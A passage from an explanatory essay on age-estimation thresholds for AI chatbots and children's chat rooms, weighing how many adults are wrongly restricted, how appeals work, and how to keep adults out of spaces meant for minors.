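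If nine in ten of the restricted adults can quickly prove their age on appeal, only about two remain restricted for each extra minor protected. This makes the default much easier to defend where every adult can appeal than where the option to appeal depends on the account.

More accurate software would hardly reduce the number of adults restricted unless the service also lowered its age threshold. Seven of the 54 ages from 18 to 71 fall below the threshold of 25, so a perfect estimate would still restrict 13 per cent of these adults, slightly more than the 12.6 per cent that Regula's software restricts. The restrictions come from the margin between 18 and 25, and they fall almost entirely on people in their late teens and early twenties.

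The share of users who are minors matters too. If only 10 of the 800 were minors, a threshold of 25 would restrict about 10 adults for each minor protected. A general chatbot can reasonably use the default, but a tax-filing service with hardly any young users would mostly inconvenience adults by using it.

### A room reserved for children

Now suppose the same software controls entry to a chat room for under-18s, and the service again treats anyone who looks younger than 25 as a minor. If 100 people aged 20 tried to get in, about 88 would succeed. Being mistaken for minors would have denied them some role play on the general chatbot, but here it gives them access to children. The adults who try hardest to get in will include those most likely to harm the children.

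Mistaking an adult for a minor also affects more people in a room meant for minors, because it exposes every child there to him. When a chatbot makes the same mistake, it inconveniences only that adult.

The room should therefore keep out anyone whose age is in doubt, but that shuts out many children. According to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*, a leading algorithm in NIST's October 2024 results recognized only 57 per cent of the children who really were 13 to 16, so the room would have kept out the other 43 per cent. Newer software probably does better.

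Appeals are harder here as well. If a chatbot wrongly restricts an adult, they can often show a driving licence, but few young children have any photo ID, so a parent or a school would have to vouch for them. That again creates the risk of a parent taking the check in the child's place.

A service that is unsure of a user's age can make different assumptions for different purposes. It can filter what she sees as if she were 14 and, until it has better evidence, keep her out of private chats with children as if she were 30. If she really is 14, she faces both restrictions and can't chat privately with friends her age in the meantime.
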